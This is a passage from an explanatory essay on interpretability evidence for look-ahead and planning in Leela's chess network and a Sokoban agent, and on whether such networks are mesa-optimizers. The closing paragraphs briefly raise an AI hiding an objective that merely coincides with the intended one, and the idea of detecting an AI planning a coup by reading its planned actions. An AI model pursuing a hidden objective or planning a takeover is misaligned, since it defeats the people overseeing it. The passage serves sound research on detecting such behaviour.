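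The reader later tested the network without looking inside it. If the network finds the first move because it has found the mate, it should also be nearly certain of winning. The reader collected 1,895 composed chess problems, each with exactly one winning move. Leela's network chose that move in slightly more than half of them, but its estimated chance of winning averaged only around 40% when it chose correctly and 30% when it didn't. Longer mates were no harder for it than short ones, whereas a player who calculates usually finds them harder.

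This is good evidence that the network did not calculate those problems to the end. Jenner replied that they were probably too hard, so that many of the correct first moves were natural-looking guesses. Jenner's own puzzle set excluded any that a weak network could guess. The two results are compatible if look-ahead contributes only in some tactical positions and the network relies mostly on learned patterns elsewhere, which both of them considered plausible.

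Another way to test for look-ahead is to use positions unlike the training data, where learned patterns should fail sooner than calculation. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different chess network to imitate Stockfish, excluding every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens. The network then solved 54.7% of puzzles with such sets, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. It had clearly not just memorised positions, but this doesn't show that it calculates, because a flexible learned pattern could also work with an extra queen.

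On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the network still made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but it picked one of Stockfish's ten best moves in only 13.8% of cases. This measure is harsh because so many knights probably offer many ways to win. Even so, a program that really searched would have done much better. The most direct version of the test would be to remove one tactical theme from the training of Leela's network and see whether it could still work the theme out, but nobody appears to have done this.

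There is stronger evidence from Sokoban, a much simpler game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the procedure a Sokoban network follows. Certain channels store the direction in which the network will push a box from each square. These directions form paths, which the network's weights extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that another path can replace it.

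That is a recognisable planning procedure whose steps can be checked one by one. It is also relevant to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, because the Sokoban network learned by reinforcement learning without being given a model of the game, and Taufeeque and colleagues found part of such a model in its weights. An agent trained in this way can therefore learn to plan, as Ngo had predicted for far more general systems. It is still unknown whether OpenAI Five did so.

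### What remains open about search and goals

The chess results are strong evidence that a policy network can do more than react to the present position. In complicated tactical puzzles, Leela's network represents specific future moves, and its choice depends on them. Jenner's post distinguishes this from search, which would also require the network to compare several lines. Cruz's work gives some evidence that the network does compare lines, but nobody has found a search tree in it or shown how deep or wide one might be. The look-ahead claim also covers only a small share of positions, as Jenner noticed that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions.

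These findings may not apply to AlphaZero, whose network was convolutional and had no attention heads that could link h4 directly to g6. The Leela network in these studies is a later transformer, which its developers trained on games that an earlier network had played with tree search. Still, both networks learned to match the choices of a search, and DeepMind's probes had found hints that AlphaZero's network took account of the next move. Look-ahead in AlphaZero is therefore plausible, but testing this would require repeating the patching on a convolutional chess network, and open ones exist.

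A network that searches is a mesa-optimizer only if it also explicitly represents its objective. Jenner thinks Leela's network is unlikely to contain such a representation. The network could look ahead using many chess-specific rules, none of which represents winning in general. To show that it does represent an objective, researchers would have to find the part that represents the desired outcome, change it, and observe the network planning for a different outcome.

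The forgotten puzzles are mild evidence that no single objective explains the network's choices. Sandmann and colleagues had the network estimate the chance of winning after the correct move and after the move it had chosen. It rated the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the network was given the resulting positions for these estimates but not when it chose its move. Still, a system that chose moves purely for their expected result should not so often choose a move that it rates as worse once the move has been played.

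Another reader of Jenner's post hoped that look-ahead might make an explicit objective unnecessary for safety. If researchers could read which future actions justify an AI's present ones, they could tell whether it was planning a coup. Jenner answered that chess has a simple, known set of states and moves, and that researchers can use stronger engines to find the correct reason for a move, which would rarely be possible elsewhere. Even in chess, Jenner added, the results could not show whether a network was trying to win or had some other objective that usually coincides with winning. Jenner thought a lot more work on Leela might make it possible to tell the two apart.
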